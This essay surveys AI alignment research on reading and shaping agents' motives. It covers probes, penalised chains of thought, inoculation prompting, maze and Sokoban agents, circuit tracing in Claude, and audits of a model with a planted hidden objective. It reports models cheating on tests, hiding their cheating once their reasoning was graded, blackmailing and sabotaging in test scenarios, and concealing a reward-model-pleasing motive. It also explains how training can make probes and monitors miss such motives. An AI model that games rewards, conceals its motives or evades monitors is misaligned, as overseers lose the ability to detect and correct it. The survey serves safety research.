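
It isn't clear which kind of motive a forecast should describe. Evans currently guesses that most sophisticated behaviour comes from the character a model plays, according to Qureshi (2026), who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours. But Evans also thinks that cheating on tasks may point to a motive to maximise reward that isn't fully part of that character. The Anthropic model that learned to cheat sometimes wrote in its chain of thought that its real goal was reward, then told the user that its goal was to be helpful. A fitness-seeker would be expected to do this, but a model that had taken on the character of a cheat might write the same thing.

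If overseers know that some of an agent's training data had undisclosed flaws, or that the agent could pass some of its training tasks by cheating, they can check its plans most closely in similar situations. To stop checking elsewhere, they would need forecasts of motives that developers wrote down before training and that proved correct in models as capable as the one they want to trust.

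## Whether interpretability can guide training without becoming unreliable

Developers who can't predict an agent's motives might still be able to watch them form and adjust the training in response. The 2022 participant's case for replacing plan evaluation depended on developers reading the agent's reasons during training, strengthening the good ones and weakening the bad ones. But this training may change what the interpretability tools detect without changing the agent's motives.

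### How a penalty can miss its target

Imagine a programming agent with a motive to cheat on tests. The motive has strength a, and a probe detects a fraction c of it, so the probe's reading is ac. Cheating earns a reward of b per unit of strength, and developers subtract λ times the reading. The agent's total reward is

J = ba − λac

Training moves a and c in whichever direction raises J:

∂J/∂a = b − λc

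∂J/∂c = −λa

The second expression is negative as long as the motive exists, so training keeps making the motive harder to detect. The first expression determines whether the motive itself weakens. With b = 1, λ = 2 and c = 0.9, the motive weakens at first, because 1 − 1.8 is negative. But if any of the motive remains when c falls below 0.5, it starts to grow, and the probe registers less and less of it.

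Real networks are far more complicated, but the example suggests two ways to make a penalty safer. Developers can stop rewarding cheating, which removes b, or put the probe where training can't easily change c.

### What happens to written reasoning

Chains of thought provide the clearest evidence because researchers can compare what a model mentions with what it does. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes a passage on reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task as intended, from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The passage discusses a training run whose scoring took the model's written reasoning into account.

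During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run whose scoring ignored the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so scoring the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions.

If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while the ones the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the model by its vocabulary would have thought it was cheating much less. The run was small and Google did not use it for any production model, but it shows that the readout can fall while hacking increases.

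OpenAI accidentally did something similar while training models it later released. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's discovery that some of its grading models could see its agents' chains of thought. Anthropic had also exposed chains of thought to graders, in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI found no easily measured effect on the rewards, and its score for how well people can monitor the reasoning stayed fairly constant.

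Redwood Research mostly accepted OpenAI's conclusion that little harm was done, but described how the checks could have missed something. The affected grader scored 1.5% of one model's training attempts. If the model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of those, and the grader marked it down each time, the penalty would have affected only about 15 attempts in a million. Training runs are now so large that this might still teach a model to stop mentioning the goal. Redwood tentatively estimated a 3% chance that the models had learned to suppress mentions of misaligned goals or something similarly concerning.

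In that case, overseers could probably still see a harmful action in the chain of thought while the model was planning it, but they would have lost evidence about the motive behind it. Accidental grading of this kind is therefore a greater threat to replacing plan evaluation with an understanding of motives than to plan evaluation itself.

Reasoning can also become misleading even when no grader penalises it for mentioning cheating. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an attempt to use openly available models to reproduce Anthropic's work on models that learn to cheat. When the researchers added a penalty for straying from the original model's behaviour, the model cheated but wrote reasoning about solving the problem honestly. This may be because honest-sounding reasoning was closer to what the original model would have written.

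Most models can't control their reasoning on request. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking followed instructions about its chain of thought only 0.3% of the time when the reasoning was 10,000 characters long. That makes deliberate concealment less likely, but training can make silent cheating more common even in a model that lacks this control. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, is unusually good at controlling its reasoning, which nobody knew when Google released it because the test did not yet exist.

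### Asking for the bad behaviour

Developers can influence what a model learns without scoring any readout. One method is inoculation prompting, which Tan, Woodruff and colleagues tested on GPT-4.1 (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025). They fine-tuned the model on examples with an added instruction that asked for the trait they didn't want, then tested it without the instruction.

In the simplest experiment, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to do both. After training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" added to each example, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

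Tan and colleagues favour the explanation that the instruction makes the trait less surprising. If a model gives probability p to a Spanish answer over an English one, each Spanish example pushes it towards Spanish in proportion to 1 − p. Without the instruction, p might be 0.01, and the push is 0.99. An instruction that raises p to 0.9 cuts the push to 0.1, so there is much less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

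The same method works on emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code, examples of cheating, and answers expressing unpopular tastes in art and music. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the examples substantially reduced misalignment in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow habit in the data. For insecure code, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors also worked, but a similarly worded instruction that didn't mention them failed. Developers therefore have to know or guess what they are inoculating against.

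Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning for its production models. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this substantially reduced the broader misalignment Anthropic had seen in models that learned to cheat. An inoculation prompt might tell the model that cheating is allowed on coding tasks. The model can then earn the same rewards for the same cheating, but it has less reason to become the kind of model that cheats against its users' wishes. The reduction is good evidence that rewards alone don't determine which motive training produces. However, the amount of misalignment that accompanies cheating seems to vary. In an attempt to reproduce Anthropic's work, models consistently learned to cheat but became badly misaligned only on some of the tests.

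### What inoculation leaves behind

Inoculation can leave the bad behaviour waiting for a cue. Dubiński and colleagues tested this along with two other common remedies, mixing bad data with good data and training on good data afterwards. They asked models the usual questions for detecting emergent misalignment, then asked them again with something added that resembled the training data:

| Training | Cue | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
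|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat (GPT-4o) | Answer in a Python template | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats (GPT-4o) | Answer in a Python template | near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching (GPT-4.1) | Question framed as class material | near 0% | 7.1% |

Evans found earlier that a legitimate reason for requesting insecure code almost removes the misalignment, but the last row shows that the reason can also become a cue that brings it back.

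It can be hard to guess which prompts will trigger the unwanted behavior in inoculated models. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment with 90 facts about Hitler, adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without any instruction at test time, seven of the ten resulting models called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of answers. With the original instruction, the rate was close to 100%. Some models also called themselves Hitler when told to be funny, or even when told never to adopt unexpected characters. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and only instructions very close to it made the models call themselves Hitler.

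The problem can be smaller when a model learns from its own answers, as it does in reinforcement learning. After training on false trivia answers it had written itself, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time under the original instruction and never under two similar ones. After training on another model's false answers, it gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time under the original instruction. But training on its own answers did not help one of the other models tested, so the method is not dependable.

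Activations offer some help in finding the cues. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt is more likely to bring back the suppressed behaviour if it puts the model in an internal state similar to the one the inoculation prompt produces. This similarity predicted the strongest cues better than similarity in wording did. Overseers could use it to decide where to keep checking plans, but it doesn't justify stopping the checks elsewhere.

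### Steering and removing concepts

Two other methods use interpretability more directly. In both, developers find a direction in the model's activations that represents an unwanted trait and use it during fine-tuning.

A persona vector is a direction for a character trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains how to get one from nothing more than a description of the trait. Developers collect answers that show the trait and answers that don't, and subtract the average activations:

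v = mean(x with the trait) − mean(x without it)

They then add αv to the activations during fine-tuning, which pushes the model towards the trait they want to avoid. If fitting the training examples requires a trait strength of 1 and steering supplies 0.8, training only has to add 0.2 to the model's own tendency, and only that 0.2 remains when the developers switch the steering off. This works like inoculation prompting, but changes the activations instead of the prompt. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a second paper on that method with the same main title, points out that changing the prompt is simpler. Steering needs a good direction and a suitable α, because too strong a push would train the model to counteract it.

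Concept ablation removes the direction instead. If v has length one, developers replace each activation x with

x′ = x − (v · x)v

throughout fine-tuning. Later layers can't use what lies along v, so training has little reason to strengthen it. The experiment that eliminated broad misalignment by removing a small set of character-related directions used this method.

Removing a direction can leave the model without a trait it needs to fit the training examples, so training may build the trait out of other directions. Steering avoids this problem by supplying the trait. Choosing the wrong direction can also do harm, as Li and colleagues found when they used one taken from another model.

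Neither method rewards the model for a good probe reading, so neither creates the incentive, present in the formula for J, to hide a motive from the probe. Both come close to what the participant had in mind in 2022, but they work on traits that developers have already named, so they offer little protection against a motive that nobody suspects.

### Training on reasons

Correct behaviour in the training data is not enough to produce good motives. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, co-authored by Turner, describes a model that became more likely to cheat after fine-tuning on examples with correct outcomes. The reasoning in half of the examples mentioned a test case, and in 32% it stated an intention to pass the tests. The model may have learned from this reasoning as well as from the honest solutions.

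Anthropic tried to use this effect by giving its models better reasons to learn from. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could advance its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant resisted similar temptations reduced this only to 15%. When the answers in the training examples also tended to discuss the assistant's ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

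In a much less similar dataset, users described their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Training on three million tokens (pieces of text) of this data produced the same improvement as 85 million tokens of the original kind, and the resulting model also did better on a broader test of misaligned behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have.

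Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. Training on a large dataset of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The researchers think the model originally misbehaved because gaps in its safety training left it to act as AIs often do in fiction.

This evidence makes it more likely that training on reasons can shape motives. However, the reasons were explanations addressed to users, and the researchers judged success by behaviour. A model could learn to give admirable explanations without its behaviour depending on them. The better results in unfamiliar situations make that less likely but don't rule it out.

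Training a model on near copies of a behavioural test can make the test unreliable, for the same reason that penalising a probe's readout can make the probe unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained in this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Developers therefore do not avoid the problem by giving up interpretability as a guide to training.

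The most closely matched training is also not always the safest. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared several kinds of harmless fine-tuning that developers might do before a model is trained on bad data. Only a self-recognition task reduced all four measures of misalignment in GPT-4.1. In a smaller model that was later trained on risky financial advice, preparatory datasets matched to finance and medicine made misalignment worse than no preparation.

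### Probes as rewards

Some researchers reward a model based on a probe's output. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used this approach at the interpretability company Goodfire to reduce false claims by Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. One pair of probes located claims that were probably false. The model then kept, retracted or corrected each claim, and other probes rewarded it for good retractions and corrections.

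With the whole system running, the model made 58% fewer false claims and did about as well as before on standard benchmarks. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 if a stronger model with web search had computed them. Only 10 of the 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims by itself. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the text while the model was still writing, and 13 from the corrections themselves. Most of the improvement therefore depended on probes that keep running after training, much as a plan checker would.

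To make the probes harder to fool, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the trained model's answers. Training could change those answers, but not the frozen copy's activations on a given text. In the example of the cheating agent, this makes it much harder for training to reduce c. After training, the reward probes worked about equally well on either model's activations. The researchers concluded that learning to correct mistakes had been easier than learning to evade the probes, but said this might change with more training.

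Google is more cautious. According to a passage of its safety report reproduced in the review *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company avoids training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal, so that chains of thought remain useful for monitoring. The two positions are partly compatible, because the incentive to fool a probe is strongest when the behaviour it detects is highly rewarded. The Goodfire model got little or no reward for false claims, whereas Google's model was rewarded for hacks. A motive to cheat or gain power is more like Google's case.

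Developers who use a probe's verdicts as a reward also need to know what the probe responds to. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe that detects cheating in code. Some features from a sparse autoencoder seemed to explain the probe's verdicts. Removing those features changed about a third of the verdicts when the probe read the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activations, but almost none when it read the activations themselves, so the probe relied mostly on information outside those features. A reward based on such a probe could strengthen something the developers haven't identified.

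### A test that would settle the matter

An experiment could show whether this kind of training changes a model's motives or only the readings of them. Researchers would use one probe to guide training and keep a different method of reading motives out of it. They would then test the trained model on tasks where they can recognise cheating without either method, for example because they planted the loopholes themselves.

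If cheating becomes rare and the held-out method correctly identifies the cheating that remains, the training has probably changed the motive. If the training probe shows an improvement but the model cheats as much as before, the training has changed the probe's reading rather than the motive. The most worrying result would be that the held-out method misses the cheating too, because training the model to score well on one instrument would then have made it opaque to others.

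The Goodfire experiment comes close. Prasad and colleagues never rewarded the model for satisfying the probes that locate false claims. On the trained model's text, with corrections inserted as it wrote, 85% of the claims these probes flagged were false, and the probes caught 56% of all false claims. But both sets of probes learned from the same grader's labels, so they could share its blind spots. A false claim is also much easier to verify than a motive. The training lasted only 360 steps, and Redwood Research's concern is about weak pressure over enormous training runs, so the experiment would have to be repeated at a scale close to that of the models people want to trust.

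The held-out method must also play no part in deciding which model to release. Suppose a training procedure always produces a harmful motive, and the method misses it one time in ten. Developers who start again whenever the method detects the motive will need ten attempts on average to get a model that passes, and the model they release will still have the motive. They could infer from a record of the failed attempts that the method had probably missed the motive in that model.

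## Whether the mechanism behind a decision can be found in a network

Overseers who want to rely on an agent's motives have to find them in the network first. Researchers have come closest to this with small agents that play simple games. They can see everything such an agent sees, edit any number inside it, and watch what it does next.

### A maze agent with two goals

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a 3.5-million-parameter network that the CoinRun researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. The agent was rewarded for reaching the cheese, which during training was always in the top-right five-by-five squares of the maze. Turner supervised the study.

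When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. In about 5,200 mazes where the routes to the two places fork, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Mini and colleagues could predict its choice with 82.4% accuracy from three distances: the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, the straight-line distance between them, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. Straight-line distances would not help an agent that only wanted to reach the cheese quickly, because it has to walk around the walls. This agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, rather like the person in Turner's example who grabs candy when it comes into view.

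About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid that corresponds roughly to the maze. In 11 of the channels, the strongest activations followed the cheese wherever the researchers put it.

To test whether the agent used these channels, researchers replaced their activations with ones recorded in a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect decisions largely by carrying information about the cheese's position, although they seem to carry some other information too.

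The researchers could also redirect the agent by changing just one of 32,768 activations. When they set that activation to a high value, the agent often ignored the cheese and walked to the part of the maze that matched the activation's position in its channel.

But this often failed. Mini and colleagues measured success by the agent's typical probability of making the right move at each step of the direct path to the chosen square. In 13 × 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. With a 0.695 chance at each step, an agent would complete a ten-step path without a mistake less than 3% of the time, though it might still arrive after a detour. The agent was hardest to steer to squares far from its usual route to the corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, which suggests that the network has other ways of following cheese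 that the researchers didn't find.

### How a Sokoban agent plans

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a network that had learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in method of planning. The network processes the board several times before each move.

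The researchers trained probes to predict, from the activations for one square, whether, and in which direction, the agent would next push a box off that square. The predictions for all the squares form a map of arrows, which usually traces connected routes from the boxes to the targets. Over the first few moves, the routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a route turned out to be blocked, the arrows changed to a different one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the arrows predicted its later actions more accurately.

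A forecast could be accurate even if the agent didn't use the arrows, so Bush and colleagues tried to change its plan. They built 200 levels where the agent could walk a short or a long route, and another 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and its direction for the first move of the long route to the activations for the square where that route begins. Depending on which layer they edited, the agent then walked the long route in 90.1% to 98.8% of levels, and pushed the box along the long route in 56.2% to 80.6%. Random directions of similar size worked about a third of the time at best.

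*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how a network of the same design builds these routes. The researchers could read the plan without probes. Of the network's 96 channels, each covering the whole board, 59 store planned movements. If a channel for "push right" is active at a square, the agent plans to push a box right when the box gets there.

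The network builds a route in the following way:

1. Activations appear next to the boxes and targets, as the first and last pieces of possible routes.
2. The weights between channels extend each piece by one square at a time. They favour going straight on, so a route usually turns only when something is in the way.
3. Walls produce negative activations. These spread back along a route that has hit a wall and weaken it, so that another route can take over.
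4. If two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

The researchers tested the third step by making the negative activations at walls positive. In one level, the network then planned a route through a wall. In a larger test on cases where a planned route would normally have weakened, the change prevented this 85.1% of the time in channels for distant moves and 48.9% of the time in channels for the next few moves.

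They also checked that the 59 channels store the plan. When they erased what these channels carried over from one move to the next, the share of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Editing the channels for box movements made the agent switch to a move the researchers had chosen in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% when they used a probe. For the agent's own movements, editing the channels worked in 53.2% of cases and using a probe in 20.7%. The probes had given weight to channels that were only correlated with the plan, which is the weakness Sharkey and colleagues warn about.

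The explanation also helped the researchers fix a failure. The agent had trained on 10 × 10 boards and could solve zigzag levels only up to 15 × 15, because the activations faded along longer routes. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 let it solve them up to 25 × 25. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main structures in four other networks that they trained separately.

Even so, they couldn't label 21 of the 96 channels. They also couldn't explain how the agent decides to leave one box and work on another, or why its plan sometimes changes when they slightly alter an obstacle's shape or move the agent by one square. These are the decisions an overseer would want to understand, because they are hard to predict from the rules of the game.

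### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Nobody has explained a whole language model in this much detail, but researchers can trace how a model arrives at one word in response to one prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) does this for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs, diagrams of which features influenced which others on the way to the answer.

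When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model output "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might have first identified the state as Texas. In the graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A weaker path also leads directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning.

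The researchers then tested the graph on the model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it gave answers that weren't capitals. They also replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, which they had found by asking the same question about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the answer depended on an intermediate step that represents the state.

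They needed these tests because the graph first describes a substitute for the model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how they build it. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a part that transforms the information at each position. The researchers train a network called a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the second part using features. The strength of an arrow from feature s to feature t is

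A = aₛ × w

where aₛ is how active s is and w is the weight of the connection from s to t. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input. If "Texas" received 3 units from "Dallas" and 1 from everything else, the graph would attribute three-quarters of its input to "Dallas".

On its own, the best substitute for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next word as the original on only 50% of a set of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the substitute for each prompt they study. They copy the original's attention and add the difference between the two models at every step as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. The corrected substitute gives exactly the same output as the original, but it may get there in a different way.

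The Sacramento test avoids much of this problem because the researchers observed the original model's answer. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, treat the test as the best available standard for explaining a model's internal states, but point out that it is still limited because the features the researchers edited came from the substitute model. They also note that each graph takes a great deal of human work, while people use a production model billions of times a day.

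Lindsey and colleagues found their graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. If that rate held for an agent's decisions, overseers who traced 20 of them would have a good explanation for about five. They couldn't assume the other 15 were similar, because the easiest decisions to trace may be the simplest.

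### Planning a rhyme in advance

The same researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model's second line ended in "rabbit". Although the model writes one word at a time, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line, so it did not wait until the end of the line to look for a rhyme.

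Suppressing the "rabbit" features at that point led the model to write a line ending in "habit", with different words leading up to it. When the researchers added features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 poems, the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. In the carrot couplet, the edit worked only at the line break. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems, either because the transcoder missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. Other researchers have since repeated the rhyme result with natural language autoencoders.

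It is less clear how many other models plan rhymes this way. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) looked for the same mechanism in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Edits to these models affected the rhyme only when made just before the model wrote it. When Jacopin made the edit at the line break, the added word usually became the first word of the new line, and the rhyme didn't change.

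The features might have been the wrong ones, because Jacopin had to find them by a different method, which favours features for words the model is about to write. So Jacopin also replaced the entire activation at the line break, in every layer, with one from a similar poem that rhymed differently. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin concludes that the original finding may not extend to models this small, but doesn't claim to have refuted it.

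Larger models seem to plan more. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), probes were clearly more accurate at the line break than at the next position only in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports some signs of planning even in the smallest models it covers, and stronger signs in larger models and those trained to follow instructions. But *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) finds that Qwen-3 models use little planning in couplets, although the larger ones produce a rhyme more than half the time.

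Two models can therefore write equally good rhymes using different mechanisms. An overseer who has found a mechanism in one model still has to look for it in the next, even if both behave the same way.

### No single list of features

Both the graphs and the tests depend on features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that sparse autoencoders don't provide one correct list of a network's features. With such a list, overseers could go through the features and note which ones might be part of a harmful motive.

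"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compared autoencoders of different sizes by moving features from a larger one into a smaller one. Some of the added features captured information that the smaller one had missed. The paper then trained a second autoencoder on the features of the first, and found that many features from a large autoencoder were combinations of features from a smaller one. A feature for "Austin", for example, might break down into "Texas" and "capital city". Making the autoencoder larger therefore adds missing concepts, but it also produces features that aren't basic units.

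This doesn't undermine the Sacramento result, because a group of features can affect an answer even if another method would divide it differently. But it makes it harder to show that a motive is absent. One autoencoder might have a feature for "deceive the overseer", while another has separate features for "overseer" and "conceal" that each look harmless alone. Leask and colleagues suggest either looking for basic units another way or choosing an autoencoder size that suits the task.

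### Words the model does not write

In July 2026, Anthropic published a method that doesn't need a learned list of features. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes how researchers used it to find concepts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was reasoning with but had not written down. They call it the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculate

J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(t)

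Here h(t) is the activation at position t in that layer, and h(final, t′) is the last layer's activation at the same or a later position. J measures how a small change in h(t) affects h(final, t′), averaged over 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by J and then applying the model's usual final step for choosing a word gives a ranked list of the words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later.

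The lists often contain concepts that are in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, they included signs that the model had detected a bug in code and had identified a search result as an attempt to manipulate it. In tests of its behaviour, words such as "leverage" appeared while it was considering how to act, and "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared when it seemed to have detected the test. Removing those representations could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had not shown before.

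In other experiments, the researchers suppressed the representations that the lens picks out. The model still wrote fluently, but it struggled with more complex reasoning that it had to do without writing anything down. This suggests that the words in the lists are part of how the model reasons, although much of its processing happens elsewhere.

The researchers also trained a model to state ethical principles if interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" appeared in the lists. Most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers removed the representations of those words, so the better behaviour depended on them. Anthropic had not shown such a dependence when it trained models on explanations of good conduct.

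The lens works with single words or pieces of words, so it can miss a concept that takes several words to express. Its results are also mostly unreadable in the first third of the network. Even when a word is on the list, it doesn't show how the model is using the concept. "Trick" appeared in a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, where it probably reflected the model's intention. The same word could appear in a model that is checking whether someone is trying to trick it.

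### How a plan is computed and why it is preferred

Researchers can trace how a model reached its answer without learning why it took that route. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model couldn't calculate the cosine unaided. According to the graph, it divided 4 by 5 and reported 0.8 as the cosine, so that its calculation would lead to the suggested answer. Suppressing the features for this backward step made the model less likely to write 0.8.

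The graph can't show why the model used the suggestion, because it copies the original model's attention without explaining why the model attended to the suggestion. The model might have been trying to please the user, or it might use any hint it is given. The difference matters to an overseer because a motive to please people would affect many other decisions.

To explain a preference, researchers have to find something in the network that reverses the agent's choice when they change it, while the other options remain available. The maze study only partly met this standard. Mini and colleagues computed the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted it as the agent moved. The agent became much less likely to go for the cheese, but in many mazes it behaved just as it did when there was no cheese. The edit probably changed whether the agent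 registered the cheese, not how strongly cheese attracted it.

A similar edit for the top-right corner made the agent more likely to go there. Mini and colleagues suspect that the network represents how much priority the corner has and that the edit raised it. However, subtracting the same activations did not make the agent less likely to go to the corner, so they have not found a simple way to both raise and lower this preference. Their three distances predict which goal the agent usually pursues, but they don't explain how the network computes that choice.

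Taufeeque and colleagues explained why their Sokoban agent usually chose the shortest route for a box. Routes in its plan grow by about one square at a time, and the first complete route suppresses the others, so a short route normally wins because the network finishes it first. They found nothing in the plan that represented a route's length, even though the agent lost 0.1 points of reward for every step and might have been expected to value short routes.

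To test this, they started the network with two partly built routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. Each needed two more squares to reach the target. The network chose the longer route, which had a stronger activation when it reached the target because of how the network extends straight lines. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one still needed two, the network chose the shorter one.

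In ordinary levels, an agent that values short routes usually behaves the same way as one that takes the first route it completes. The researchers could tell the two explanations apart because they knew how the network stores its plans and could write unfinished ones into it. Among these studies, this is the clearest case where understanding a mechanism corrected a reasonable guess about what an agent prefers. But the agent is tiny, and the researchers still can't explain some of its other choices.

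The closest equivalent in language models is a case where the motive was already known. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to seek high scores from reward models, which rate answers during training, by exploiting their supposed biases. One supposed bias was toward poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself. They found a feature for the biases that was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of the same texts without the conversation format.

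Suppressing this and related features reduced the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. In an answer about law schools, it reduced irrelevant advice to call the emergency services from 42% to 6%, and to vote from 56% to zero. The model's choices in these cases depended on its representation of what reward models like, so the researchers had found a cause of the preference as well as the steps that produced the words.

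The model also recommended chocolate as an ingredient for soup, another of the supposed biases. The features for the biases had only a weak influence here, although suppressing them was enough to change the answer to "vegetables". Most of the influence towards chocolate came from features for cooking in general, probably because training had directly rewarded the model for adding chocolate to recipes. The model had begun adding chocolate to please reward models, but this had partly become a habit, so overseers who removed the motive would still have to check the recipes.

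## Whether audits find motives that were deliberately planted

Lindsey and colleagues could check what they found in the model that recommended chocolate for soup, because other researchers had planted its motive. The motives of ordinary models aren't known in advance, so nobody can check whether an auditor's report on them is correct. Researchers therefore test auditing methods on model organisms, which are models with a flaw that the researchers know about but the auditors don't.

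### The chocolate model

Samuel Marks and colleagues made the chocolate model in 2025. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how it learned its motive. The first stage of training included invented documents about an academic paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford, that listed 52 biases shared by all reward models. The biases included a liking for recipes with chocolate and, more harmfully, a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to hide this.

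Auditors succeed only if they discover that the model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, all come from what it has learned about reward models.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective with the help of tools that included sparse autoencoders. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that success in these earlier audits depended crucially on access to the training data. When other researchers repeated the exercise with automated auditors, the auditors could find the objective using a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but not using one whose training data left out the invented documents. The autoencoder may have helped mainly as a way to search for those documents.

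Finding the training data responsible for a planted motive is a fair way to win an auditing game, but it may not work on motives that nobody planted. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the data responsible for a real motive might be extremely rare, or there might be no specific data to find.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in May 2026. An NLA uses two modified copies of the model under study:

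1. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of one word in a fixed prompt, and writes a short description of it.
2. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from, reads the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation.

Training minimizes the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns directly from its errors, and the verbalizer learns through reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when the reconstructor's estimate is closer to h.

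At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave it a warm start. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read pieces of text and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one, then trained both copies on these summaries. During later training, a penalty kept the verbalizer close to this style of writing. The warm start and the penalty make the descriptions readable English, since the main objective doesn't require them to be readable or true.

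The researchers measured success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

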